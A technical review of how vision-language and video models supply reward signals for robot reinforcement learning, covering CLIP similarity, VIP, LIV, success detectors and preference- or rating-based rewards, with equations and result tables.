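On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or opening a tap, the text reward often got the arm to the object but no further. Adding one full demonstration, including the robot's actions, raised performance by about 200 percent.

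In the simulated kitchen that Cui and colleagues used, Sontakke and colleagues replaced the sentence with a video of one successful demonstration. Agents learned to move a kettle, open a sliding cabinet and open a hinged one. They also copied how the demonstrator moved. In the video for the hinged cabinet, the arm twirled its wrist. The trained agent did the same, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. A reward for resembling a video depends on how the arm moves as well as on the result, whether or not the way it moves matters to the task.

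Videos from outside the simulator also worked as goals. A phone video of a person opening a fridge served as the goal for opening a simulated door, and videos of cartoon hands served as goals for tasks with a button and a drawer. In one experiment, the team made a goal by taking the vector for a video of a robot pressing a button, subtracting the vector for "red button" and adding the one for "green drawer". An agent trained with this goal closed the drawer better than one trained only with a sentence describing the task.

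Agents learned almost nothing when CLIP replaced the video model and scored only the last frame. The tasks and models differed from those in the humanoid experiments, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A drawer that has moved a few centimetres changes little of the picture, while a kneeling figure fills much of it.

RoboCLIP also relied on the true reward to choose its best policy after training for a fixed number of steps. That reward would not be available on a real robot, so a person would have to watch the agent's progress. *RL-VLM-F* (2024), which trained agents on a generative model's comparisons, later tested the text version of RoboCLIP on three Meta-World tasks using the original code and found that it performed poorly.

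### Tasks with several steps

In most of these experiments, the agent had to reach one recognisable end state. Similarity is less useful when the agent has to do several things in order. Cui and colleagues examined this by comparing each moment in recordings of furniture assembly with a picture of every intermediate goal. The finished table contains all the earlier stages, so it had the highest similarity scores on average, but the scores didn't clearly show when the robot had completed a stage.

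*ARM-FM* (2025) trained agents on CLIP similarity in MiniGrid, a set of simple grid puzzles in which a red triangle picks up keys and opens doors. The agents made no progress on any of the puzzles tested. A reward for resembling the final picture gives an agent little reason to fetch a key first, since holding a key doesn't look much like standing at the goal.

MiniGrid is also a hard test for CLIP because its images are flat diagrams, unlike most images in CLIP's training data. In addition, *ARM-FM* used a description of failure ("The agent (red triangle) is far from the goal...") as the baseline for goal-baseline regularisation, where Rocamonde and colleagues had used a neutral description of the scene. These differences may have caused CLIP to fail regardless of the order of the steps.

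### What has replaced similarity

Since 2024, papers have increasingly used similarity as a baseline. *VLP* (2025) trains a model to choose the better of two robot videos, and its baselines include RoboCLIP and the method of Rocamonde and colleagues. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) compares rewards from CLIP and MineCLIP with rewards learned from a generative model's labels, on ten tasks in four environments.

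By October 2026, some papers no longer compared their methods with plain image-text similarity. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), for example, tests its method on 12 simulated and three real robot tasks against five other rewards, all from models built to judge robot behaviour, including those of Lee and colleagues and of Liang and colleagues. Its own success reward comes from GPT-5.5, a general-purpose generative model.

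The agents in the experiments above mostly began with random movements, whereas *Large Reward Models* (2026) starts with a policy that has already learned from demonstrations and uses a vision-language reward to improve it. In simulation, rewards based on progress, completion and comparisons between moments each led to a success rate above 55 percent, compared with 61 percent for the simulator's own reward.

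Similarity still has a large advantage in speed. *Reward-Zero* (2026) measured about 5 milliseconds per image for CLIP and about 2 seconds for a generative model that wrote a caption. At those speeds, scoring the 10 million steps of a humanoid training run one at a time would take CLIP 14 hours and the generative model 231 days. Most methods that use generative models therefore score only some steps, or train a smaller, faster reward model on the generative model's answers.

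*Reward-Zero* also found CLIP more accurate than captions at detecting forward progress, and then used CLIP to train agents. CLIP got 13 of 18 transitions right. One of the caption prompts got none right because it included "No actions completed" as a safe answer, which the model gave for every frame. This is little evidence against generative models in general, because the test had so few transitions and the failure came from the wording of one prompt.

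Other researchers still use similarity, but with videos instead of single images. *MVR* (2026) compares a text with videos from several camera angles and uses the similarity to supplement another reward.

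## How can a model learn from video how far a task has advanced?

Video shows which of two moments in a task comes later, unlike the captioned pictures CLIP learns from. In a video of a person closing a drawer, the early frames show it open, the last ones show it shut, and the frames in between show the steps in order. A model can learn from this order without anyone labelling how complete the task is in each frame.

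The basic idea is to train an image network to give frames close together in time nearby vectors and frames far apart in time distant ones. To measure progress, one computes the distance between the current frame's vector and that of a goal frame, such as a picture of the shut drawer. If training has worked, this distance shrinks as less of the task remains.

### Time-contrastive learning

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, filmed each activity with two cameras at once. Their training uses three frames at a time: an anchor, a positive frame that the other camera took at the same moment, and a negative frame from a slightly different moment in the same video. The network f should satisfy

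‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² + α < ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖²

where the margin α is 0.2. The anchor and the positive frame can look very different, because the cameras are in different places, while the anchor and the negative frame look almost the same. The network therefore can't rely on the background or the camera angle. It has to encode what changed between the two moments, such as how much liquid is in the cup.

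For a pouring task, the team trained the network on about an hour of video. A third of it showed people pouring, a third showed people handling cups and bottles in other ways, and a third showed robot arms with cups, so the model was not free of robot training. The reward came from comparing the robot's camera images with a single video of a person pouring:

R = −a‖wₜ − vₜ‖² − b√(c + ‖wₜ − vₜ‖²)

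Here vₜ is the vector for frame t of the person's video, wₜ is the vector for the robot's frame t, and a, b and c are constants. The squared term matters most when the vectors are far apart, and the square root keeps the reward sensitive when they are close.

A real robot arm that began with random movements learned to pour beads into a cup in 10 rounds of 10 attempts. It failed at this task with a version of the network that trained on the same footage but relied on time order alone, using one camera at a time and taking frames within 0.2 seconds of the anchor as positives.

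The reward also ties the robot to the person's pace, because it compares the robot's frame t with the person's frame t. A robot that pours perfectly but two seconds late loses reward throughout.

### R3M

Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, replaced purpose-made footage with Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of everyday activities filmed from the point of view of the people doing them. Each clip has a short written description. The training picks three frames from a clip, in the order i, j, k, and minimises

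L = −log [ e^S(zᵢ, zⱼ) / ( e^S(zᵢ, zⱼ) + e^S(zᵢ, zₖ) + e^S(zᵢ, z′) ) ]

where z is a frame's vector, S is minus the distance between two vectors, and z′ comes from a different video. This is the softmax from CLIP's training with frames in place of captions. The loss is low when frame i is closer to frame j than to the later frame k or to the unrelated frame.

The training also uses the descriptions. A small network G(z₀, zⱼ, l) takes the clip's first frame, a later frame and the description l, and learns to give higher scores to later frames and to clips that match the description. Further penalties keep the vectors compact.

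Nair and colleagues used R3M only to supply the policy's visual input. With 20 demonstrations per task, a robot in a real apartment succeeded in 56 percent of its attempts at five household tasks, compared with 24 percent when CLIP supplied the input. They left open whether R3M could also provide a reward. The reward could come from the shrinking distance to a goal picture or from the score G, and VIP and LIV later tried both.

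### VIP and the missing actions

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained their model, VIP, on the same Ego4D clips, about 72,000 of them with 4.3 million frames, but without the descriptions. They treat the distance to the goal frame as a value function. Suppose the person in a clip gets a reward of −1 at every step until the scene matches the clip's last frame, and 0 from then on. With K steps left, the value is

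V = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴷ⁻¹)

so it counts the remaining steps, with later ones weighing less. If minus the distance to the goal frame equals this value, the distance measures the remaining work.

The difficulty is that learning the value of good behaviour normally requires a record of the actions, and a video has none. The team gets around this with a result from optimisation theory called duality, which turns a problem about choosing actions into one about values. In outline:

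1. Instead of a policy, consider how often the person would be in each situation and take each action there. The aim is to maximise the expected reward, minus a penalty for departing from what people do in the videos.
2. These frequencies must be consistent. How often the person is in a situation has to match how often they start there plus how often they arrive from elsewhere. Enforcing this introduces one extra number per situation, a Lagrange multiplier, and these numbers play the role of the values V.
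3. For any given V, a formula gives the best frequencies. Substituting it leaves a problem that involves only V: minimise (1 − γ) E[V(o₀)] + log E[exp(r(o) + γV(o′) − V(o))]. Here E is an average over the videos, o₀ is a first frame, and o and o′ are consecutive frames.
4. An action matters in this expression only because it determines the next frame. If each action has one definite outcome, the video already shows that outcome as o′, and the action drops out.

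VIP doesn't train a separate network for V. It puts minus the distance in its place and adjusts the image network. Writing d for the distance to the goal frame, the loss in the team's code is

L = (1 − γ) d(o₀) + log E[exp(1 + γd(o′) − d(o))]

The signs are reversed from step 3 because the image network has to maximise the quantity that V minimises. The first term pulls the first frame of the clip towards the last. The second term is large when a frame is less than one step farther from the goal than the frame after it. Together they space the frames out in order. Any stretch of a clip can serve as a training example, with the last frame of that stretch as the goal.

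The reward is the amount by which the distance shrinks in one step:

R = d(oₜ) − d(oₜ₊₁)

Ma and colleagues tested this reward without any robot training, on 12 tasks in a simulated kitchen with three camera positions. At each decision, a planner tried 32 short sequences of actions in the simulator and used the reward to choose among them. It succeeded about 30 percent of the time, and up to 44 percent when it could try more sequences. With R3M's distances, trying more sequences often made the results worse, which suggests that the planner was finding high-reward states that had little to do with the task.

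On a real robot, the team collected about 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks, though for the drawer it used 10 demonstrations and 20 failures. The robot's policy learned only from these recordings, by copying the actions and giving more weight to those followed by a higher reward. The table compares this method's success rates with those from copying all actions equally, as percentages of 10 attempts.

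| Task | VIP, weighted by reward | VIP, equal weights | R3M, weighted by reward | R3M, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Push a bottle to a line | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The first two columns use the same demonstrations and the same visual input, so the difference between them comes from the reward. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the gap appears on every task. This is good evidence that distances learned from videos of people carry over to a robot, at least when the goal pictures come from the robot's own camera. Here the goal was an average over the final frames of the demonstrations.

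### LIV and goals in words

With VIP, someone has to produce a picture of the finished task, which often means doing the task first. LIV allows a sentence instead. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *LIV*, started from CLIP's weights and trained on EpicKitchen, a set of about 90,000 described video segments of people working in their kitchens, with 20 million frames. The loss has two parts:

L = L_VIP + E[−log( e^cos(g, l) / mean of e^cos(g′, l) )]

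The first part is VIP's loss with pictures as goals and cosine similarity in place of the earlier distance. In the second part, g is the last frame of a segment, l is the segment's description, and g′ stands for the last frames in the batch. The first part arranges the frames by how far they are from the end of the task, and the second puts the description close to the last frame. The description can then replace the goal picture, and the reward is the increase in similarity to the description from one frame to the next.

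The two parts are closely related. Ma and colleagues showed that when VIP's loss takes a sentence as its goal and every video only repeats its final frame, it equals CLIP's loss plus a constant. In that sense, CLIP's training is a special case of VIP's.

The team tested the reward by having a planner use it to choose actions in two simulated environments. The table gives the success rates, in percent, for goals written as sentences. "Adapted" means the team trained the model further on recordings from the same environment.

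| Model | Kitchen | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0 | 18.2 |
| LIV | 1.3 | 29.7 |
| CLIP, adapted with CLIP's formula | 3.2 | 30.7 |
| CLIP, adapted with LIV's formula | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| LIV, adapted with LIV's formula | 20.0 | 55.2 |

The third and fourth rows start from the same model and use the same recordings, so most of the gain from adaptation comes from using the order of the frames. But LIV was almost useless in the kitchen before it was trained on robot recordings from there. VIP had reached about 30 percent in a similar kitchen test with goal pictures, which suggests that connecting the sentence to the scene was harder than measuring progress. LIV's progress curves were also less smooth for sentences than for pictures. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) later found in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* that a generative model ordered the frames of robot videos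 more accurately than LIV.

### Video-Language Critic

VIP and LIV compute a separate vector for each frame, so they can't take into account what happened earlier in a rollout. Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, score the whole video up to the current moment. CLIP's networks encode the frames and the instruction, and a transformer reads both together and outputs a score S. The training loss is

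L = L_match + (α/N) Σ max(0, S(v₁:ₜ, c) − S(v₁:ₜ₊₁, c))

The first term is a matching loss like CLIP's, applied to N videos and their captions c. The second is a temporal ranking loss, summed over all videos and moments, where v₁:ₜ is the video up to frame t. It adds nothing if the score rises or stays level from one frame to the next, and adds the size of the fall if the score falls. Failed attempts serve only as mismatches in the first term, since there is no reason their scores should rise.

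The ranking loss helped somewhat. On 19 test scenes in which a robot grasped either the right object or a wrong one, the model gave the correct video the highest score 88.4 percent of the time with the ranking loss and 80.0 percent without it, a difference of only one or two scenes.

This model does train on robot videos. One version learned from simulated videos of all 50 Meta-World tasks, and another from 698,000 real robot recordings in the Open X-Embodiment collection. Alakuijala and colleagues then trained policies on 25 of the Meta-World tasks, always combining the model's score with a ground-truth reward for success. They measured each policy at the point in training when a policy trained with a hand-written reward would have mastered the task. Policies trained with only the success reward averaged a 58 percent success rate. Adding the score raised this to 78 percent for the version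 trained on Meta-World and to 63 percent for the version trained on real robots, though the second gain is small enough to be chance.

The team also trained the model on 40 of the tasks and tested it on six others. Policies reached 72 percent with its score and 41 percent with the success reward alone. They reached 39 percent with LIV's reward added and 16 percent with R3M's, although the team had adapted both models to the same 40 tasks. Adding a dense reward that is wrong often enough can therefore be worse than using the success reward alone.

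### Paying for closeness or for getting closer

As with progress scores, the reward can be either closeness to the goal at each step or the change in closeness. Suppose closeness runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, and two robots have four steps to open a drawer. Both get the drawer most of the way open in one step, and then it jams. One robot lets the drawer slide back, takes a better grip and finishes. The other holds it where it is.

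| Step | Finishing robot: closeness | Change | Waiting robot: closeness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | +0.8 | 0.8 | +0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | +0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

If the reward is closeness, the waiting robot earns more than the finishing robot, 3.2 to 2.8. If the reward is the change in closeness, the total is the net gain, and the finishing robot earns more, 1.0 to 0.8. The total is the net gain only if losses count as well as gains. If the program replaced negative changes with zero, a robot could earn unlimited reward by sliding the drawer back and forth.

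Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied when such extra payments are safe. They start from a task that already has a reward and add a bonus F for each move from a state s to a state s′. The best policies stay the same if the bonus has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, called the potential, is any function of the state, and γ is the agent's own discount factor. This is potential-based shaping. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

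γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that goes on forever, the first term shrinks to zero, and in one that ends, the designer can set Φ to 0 in the final state. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and because it is the same for every policy, it can't change which policy is best. A badly chosen potential may still slow learning. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other kind of bonus might make a worse policy look best. If the environment is known, more changes can be harmless, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes the full set.

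The guarantee covers a bonus on top of a correct reward. On its own, a potential-based bonus gives every policy the same total and defines no task. VIP's reward does define a task because it leaves out the factor γ. Writing C for closeness (minus the distance), Ma and colleagues split it as

C′ − C = (1 − γ)C′ + (γC′ − C)

The second part is a shaping bonus, and the first rewards closeness. If the distance is wrong, the first part rewards the wrong task, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover that error. Because the two parts differ only by the shaping bonus from a reward for closeness, rewarding change has the same best policies as rewarding closeness in a task without an end. This equivalence does not hold when rollouts are short, as in the table, or stop at success. Heavy discounting also weakens the advantage of rewarding change. With γ at 0.9, the finishing robot still scores higher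 (0.89 against 0.80), but with γ at 0.5 it scores lower (0.70 against 0.80) because its gains come later than its loss.

At each step, Alakuijala and colleagues reward the agent with the score minus its value at the start of the rollout. This reward isn't potential-based, so the agent could benefit from waiting near the goal. To counter this, they give the success reward a weight of 50 and the score a weight of 1, so that success outweighs the intermediate rewards.

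### Does later always mean closer?

R3M, VIP, LIV and Video-Language Critic all use the order of frames as a proxy for progress. For VIP, Ma and colleagues proved that the distance to the goal falls at every step of an optimal path if the value function is exact and each action has only one possible outcome. People in home videos rarely follow such a path. A short clip from Ego4D may not even show a complete task, so its last frame may not show a goal.

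Retries are one reason frame order can be a poor measure of progress. Suppose a person reaches for a drawer handle, misses, pulls back and reaches again. The hand is farther from the handle after pulling back than it was just before the miss, but frame order counts the later position as closer to the goal. If the two reaches look the same, a model given one frame at a time has to score them the same, even though the first has more steps left. Ma, Hejna and colleagues therefore equate progress with elapsed time only for expert demonstrations, and treat a poor match between the two as a possible sign that a demonstration was clumsy.

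Zhang and colleagues point out that a robot can undo what it has already achieved. Dropping an object is one example. Video-Language Critic could detect such a setback from the earlier frames, but its ranking loss penalises any fall in the score during a successful video. If a demonstrator drops a cup, picks it up and finishes the task, the score should fall at the drop, even though the training discourages this.

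Idle time affects the methods differently. If progress is elapsed time, standing still for 40 percent of a video counts as completing 40 percent of the task. The ranking loss handles idle time well because it doesn't penalize a score that stays level. VIP's loss handles it poorly. For two identical frames in a row, the exponent 1 + γd(o′) − d(o) becomes 1 − (1 − γ)d, which with VIP's γ of 0.98 stays above zero until d reaches 50, the distance for a goal the person will never reach. For a pause ten steps before the end, the correct distance would be about 9.

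These errors probably partly cancel over tens of thousands of clips, because people fumble in different ways but nearly always grasp an object before they move it. Some evidence suggests that the trained models can detect a detour. Ma and colleagues found that LIV's distance to the goal rose in the middle of one robot video, when the robot was lifting a hat higher than it needed to. Robots trained with VIP's reward also tried again after failing to shut the drawer or pick up the towel. But even on demonstrations that each showed one complete task, VIP's distance moved the wrong way at 24 percent of steps, compared with 32 percent for R3M and 44 percent for CLIP.

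Another weakness of VIP is that its distance between two states is the same in both directions, which assumes that undoing an action is as easy as doing it. A cup at the edge of a table and the same cup in pieces on the floor are only a few frames apart, but no robot can put the broken cup back as it was. Ma and colleagues saw no harm from this in their own tasks, and suggest using distances that can differ by direction as a remedy. Later reward models also train on reversed videos and failed attempts, which gives them examples of progress being lost.

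## How does a generative model judge success or choose the better attempt?

A researcher can show a generative model a rollout and ask whether the robot has finished the task. The answer works directly as a sparse reward. The researcher can also show the model two images and ask which is closer to the goal. That answer only ranks the images, so turning it into a reward takes another step.

### Has the robot finished the task?

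*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova et al., 2023) treats success detection as question answering, or SuccessVQA. The model receives a clip of eight frames, one per second, and a question such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?" The correct answer is "yes" if the clip ends with the task done and "no" otherwise. To label the clips, people watched the rollouts and marked the frame where the task was first complete.

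The team started from the 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo, a generative model from DeepMind. They fine-tuned the parts that process images and left the language part unchanged, training separately for each of three settings.

In the first setting, agents carry out requests such as "bring me the book from the living room" in a simulated house. The training data came from 546,887 rollouts. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50 percent.

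| Test in the simulated house | Fine-tuned Flamingo | Detector designed for this house |
|---|---|---|
| New rollouts, similar to the training data | 83.4 | 80.6 |
| Known tasks, new agents | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| New tasks, new agents | 59.3 | 49.9 |

Human raters reach only about 88 percent because they disagree with each other, so Flamingo was close to the practical maximum on known tasks. It did much worse on new ones, such as arranging objects in a square after training on arcs and triangles. Without fine-tuning, it scored 50 percent on all three tests.

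An episode in the house counts as a success if the model answers "yes" to any of its clips, so every clip of a failed episode adds a chance of a false positive. If each clip had an independent 10 percent chance of a mistaken "yes", a failed episode of three clips would count as a success about 27 percent of the time.

In the second setting, a real robot arm inserted gears of three sizes into a basket or removed them. Fine-tuned Flamingo scored 94 to 96 percent on insertion and 82 to 87 percent on removal, compared with 97 to 99 percent for task-specific detectors. Both sets of scores are inflated because the test set included all the training episodes. A more informative test used a camera view from behind the basket, which neither Flamingo nor the detectors had trained on. Flamingo still scored about 90 percent on insertion and 76 to 79 percent on removal, while several of the task-specific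 detectors fell almost to chance.

The third setting used Ego4D's videos of people doing everyday activities. Fine-tuned Flamingo scored 99 percent on the training videos but only 62 percent on new ones. The clips labeled as failures showed the opening moments of actions that later succeeded, so the score mostly measures how well the model tells unfinished actions from finished ones and is little evidence of how well it detects botched ones.

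Du and colleagues tried the detector on policy learning once, with the gears. Flamingo selected the successful human demonstrations, and the policies learned by copying them. These policies succeeded in 55 to 75 percent of 20 attempts per task. In a harder comparison on the large gear, with 100 attempts each, policies succeeded 30 percent of the time when Flamingo selected the demonstrations and 33 percent when the special-purpose detector did. Flamingo's slightly lower accuracy therefore did little or no harm. But because the policies only copied recordings of people, training could not find behaviour that fools the detector, as reinforcement learning could.

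### Why "yes" comes too easily

Newer models still approve many failures. *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-VL, an openly available generative model, to choose training data for a robot arm that stacks blocks, opens books, wipes a whiteboard, scoops snacks and draws circles. In each round of training, a video model generated videos of 500 rollouts per task. Qwen3-VL judged each one from 16 frames, and the policy learned to copy the rollouts that passed.

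Guo and colleagues found Qwen3-VL too inaccurate without robot training, so they fine-tuned it on real rollouts labelled as successes or failures. They also labelled 40 rollouts by hand to compare ways of reading its verdict. With a plain yes-or-no answer, the results were:

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 15 | 7 |
| Robot failed | 8 | 10 |

The model approved 8 of the 18 failures, or 44 percent, and about a third of its "yes" answers were wrong. It also missed 7 of the 22 successes. Guo and colleagues call the model's judgments overly optimistic, but in this small sample it erred in both directions and said "yes" 23 times, about as often as the robot succeeded.

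Guo and colleagues don't explain the false positives, but several causes are plausible. The question describes a successful outcome, and the model may tend to agree with it, as Memmel and colleagues suspect. A near miss also looks much like a success, with the same objects in almost the same places, and the decisive moment may fall between two sampled frames.

Models that train on robot data may also see too few failures. The video-generating model in *VLAW* had a similar problem. After fine-tuning only on expert demonstrations, it showed the robot succeeding in 11 of 20 interactions that had actually failed. After further training on the policy's own rollouts, which included many failures, it made this mistake in only 1 of 20.

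### Asking for more than 0.8

A written "yes" hides how close the decision was. A program can instead read the model's probability for "yes" and compare it with a threshold α:

R = 1 if P(yes) > α, and 0 otherwise

If the model writes its more probable answer, it answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above roughly 0.5. Guo and colleagues required a probability above 0.8, and report that this substantially reduced false positives among the 40 rollouts. TOPReward uses a similar probability to track progress over time.

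A higher threshold for the "yes" probability also rejects more real successes. In this invented example, five successful rollouts have "yes" probabilities of 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.74 and 0.40, and five failed ones have 0.90, 0.70, 0.62, 0.30 and 0.10.

| Threshold | Successes accepted | Successes missed | Failures accepted | Share of accepted rollouts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 57% |
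| 0.8 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 100% |

Raising the threshold never recovers a missed success. The success that scored 0.40 is rejected at every threshold in the table. One failure also scores higher than three of the successes, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and doing so would require a better model.

Which error matters more depends on how the rewards are used. In *VLAW*, imagined rollouts are easy to generate, so discarding a good one does little harm, but accepting a bad one means the policy copies a failure. Suppose 230 of 500 imagined rollouts succeed, which matches the starting policy's real success rate of 46 percent. At the error rates of the plain yes-or-no answer, the program would accept about 157 successes and 120 failures, so 43 percent of the training data would be failures. If a stricter threshold passed half of the successes and a tenth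 of the failures, the program would accept 115 successes and 27 failures, which would give the policy fewer good examples but reduce the share of failures to 19 percent.

A strict threshold is riskier when successes are rare. If a policy has opened a drawer once in 200 attempts and the threshold rejects that attempt, the learning algorithm has no success to reinforce.

After two rounds of training, the robot in *VLAW* succeeded in 86.8 percent of attempts on average, compared with 75.2 percent for a policy that copied only successful real rollouts. The imagined rollouts and their filter together therefore helped, but Guo and colleagues didn't train a policy with the plain yes-or-no filter, so the threshold's own contribution is unknown.

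Fine-tuning doesn't always improve a success detector. *Large Reward Models* fine-tuned a larger Qwen3-VL model on videos from 24 sources, but its accuracy at judging completion rose only from 69.23 to 69.38 percent. One likely reason is that the training labels came from each frame's position in a demonstration. A model trained on such labels learns what an unfinished task looks like but gets few examples of a robot ending in the wrong state.

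### How well do current models detect success?

Google DeepMind builds "embodied reasoning" models, which plan a robot's steps and check the results while another model controls its movements. Success detection lets the robot decide whether to retry a step or move on. In April 2026, *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reported better success detection than in version 1.5, including when the model had to combine several camera views. Gemini Robotics ER 2 followed in July. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new model detects success in raw video as well as still images, so it can catch slips and spills during a task.

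Utomo (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2*, lists the success-detection scores that Google published, in percent:

| Model | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 87.7 | 82.4 |
| Opus 5 | 83.6 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.3 | 75.4 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 83.1 | 74.7 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 82.9 | 76.0 |

General-purpose models have clearly improved a lot since Flamingo, which did no better than guessing without fine-tuning, although the tests are different. Specialising a model for robots brings a fairly small advantage here. ER 1.6 was no better than the general-purpose models on images, and ER 2 leads Opus 5 by only 1.4 points on video. ER 2 also isn't strictly zero-shot, since its documentation, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists extra training data for embodied reasoning.

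A detector that scores above 80 percent can still give mostly false rewards early in training. Suppose it correctly classifies 82.4 percent of successes and 82.4 percent of failures, and the policy succeeds in 50 of 1,000 rollouts. The detector would reward about 41 successes and 167 failures, so about four out of five rewards would be mistaken. The published scores don't separate missed successes from rewarded failures, so it's hard to tell how well these models would work as rewards.

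ER 2 is better at finding the moment when something happens, such as when a cup is full, than at judging how much progress a frame shows. Hansen and Xu report 91.3 percent accuracy at finding the moment, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. When the model had to sort frames into five levels of progress, it was right only 57.4 percent of the time.

### Which image is closer to the goal?

A comparison doesn't require the model to decide where success begins. *RL-VLM-F* builds a reward from comparisons of single images, using general-purpose models without further training. On its robot-arm tasks, the method works as follows:

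1. The agent acts for 4,000 steps, and the program stores the camera images.
2. The program draws 40 random pairs of images from the store.
3. Gemini Pro, a generative model from Google, receives a pair and the goal, such as "to open the drawer". It describes each image and any difference in how well they achieve the goal.
4. A second prompt contains this description, without the images, and asks for a label. The model answers 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if the description is unsure or finds no difference. The program discards pairs labelled −1.
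5. A small image network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred image in each remaining pair a higher score.
6. The reward model recalculates the reward for every stored step, and the policy continues learning from the new rewards.

The option to abstain matters most at the start, when many of the images show an untouched drawer and a forced choice between two of them would be noise. Splitting the prompt into two stages also improved agents' performance on three of the four tasks tested.

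At this pace, the budget of 20,000 comparisons lasts for 2 million steps. The generative model makes about one comparison per 100 steps, and the much smaller reward model scores every step.

To get from choices to scores, the method uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians developed in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If the reward model gives images A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that B wins is

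P(B beats A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(r(A) − r(B)))

Training minimises −log P for the image that the generative model chose. Suppose the scores are 0.2 for A and 0.7 for B, which the formula converts to a 62 percent chance that B wins. If the label is B, the loss is 0.47, and training widens the gap a little. If the label is A, the loss is 0.97, and training pushes the scores more strongly in the other direction. Over thousands of pairs, the scores move towards the best overall fit to the labels, so a few mistaken labels need not ruin the reward. Images that were never paired can also be compared, because the same network scores both.

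The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave all the probabilities the same. The comparisons can therefore show that a drawer is further open in one image than in another, but not that it is open far enough.

### What agents learned from comparisons

*RL-VLM-F* tested the method on CartPole and on six simulated manipulation tasks: opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it. It used GPT-4V instead of Gemini Pro for cloth folding, which Gemini had judged poorly.

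Agents trained on the comparisons did better on all seven tasks than agents trained on CLIP similarity, which solved only CartPole. On every task except the cloth one, they also matched or beat agents whose comparison labels came from the simulator's reward. They beat these agents on the sweeping task, perhaps because the simulator's reward also gives credit for grasping the cube, which isn't necessary for pushing it into the hole.

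The test images were easier to judge than images from a real robot would be. In the three robot-arm tasks, the simulator made the arm invisible to the reward model, the gripper started near the object, and the camera pointed at it. CLIP had the same advantages, so they don't explain why it did worse. The policy also received exact object positions, so the experiments tested the reward, not whether an agent could learn from images.

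The labels were more often right than wrong on every task, and they were generally more accurate when the two images differed more in true progress. The learned reward was still noisy, with many small dips along an expert's rollout.

In another control, the same generative models scored each image from 0 to 1, and a reward model learned to predict the scores. This method did worse on every task. On the drawer task, the reward model's output stayed at zero throughout an expert's rollout, probably because most of its training scores were zero. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that models usually compare alternatives more reliably than they assign absolute scores.

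### Ratings instead of comparisons

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* that a comparison needs about twice as much input as a rating and conveys little information, and that discarding unclear pairs wastes queries. Their method, ERL-VLM, instead asks the vision-language model to rate a single image or short sequence on a coarse scale, such as "bad", "average" or "good".

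The reward model's scores for a sequence add up to a total, which the program rescales to a number R between 0 and 1. Boundaries b₀ = 0, b₁, b₂ and so on, up to 1, divide that range into ratings. The probability of rating i is proportional to

exp(−(R − bᵢ)(R − bᵢ₊₁))

If R lies between the two boundaries, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive and the rating becomes more likely. If R lies outside them, the exponent is negative.

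Early in training, almost every rating is "bad", and a reward model can fit such data by always predicting "bad". Luu and colleagues therefore include examples of each rating in every training batch and give rare ratings more weight. They also use a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, which brought the largest improvement.

With the same generative model and the same number of queries, ERL-VLM did better than *RL-VLM-F* and CLIP similarity on most tests, which covered three robot-arm tasks and four types of task in simulated kitchens. *RL-VLM-F* matched it at opening a drawer but learned almost nothing in the kitchens, where each task was limited to 75 queries. On a real robot, a policy trained on 50 demonstrations opened a drawer in 60 percent of attempts with rewards from the ratings, compared with 37 percent with a sparse reward and 23 percent from only copying the demonstrations.

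These results conflict less than they seem to with the failure of numerical scores in *RL-VLM-F*. That paper's control used a continuous scale and didn't balance the data. A coarse scale is easier to apply consistently, and even four rating levels worked worse than two or three. Two levels worked best for sweeping a puck into a hole, where the outcome is clear, and three for a drawer, which can be partly open.

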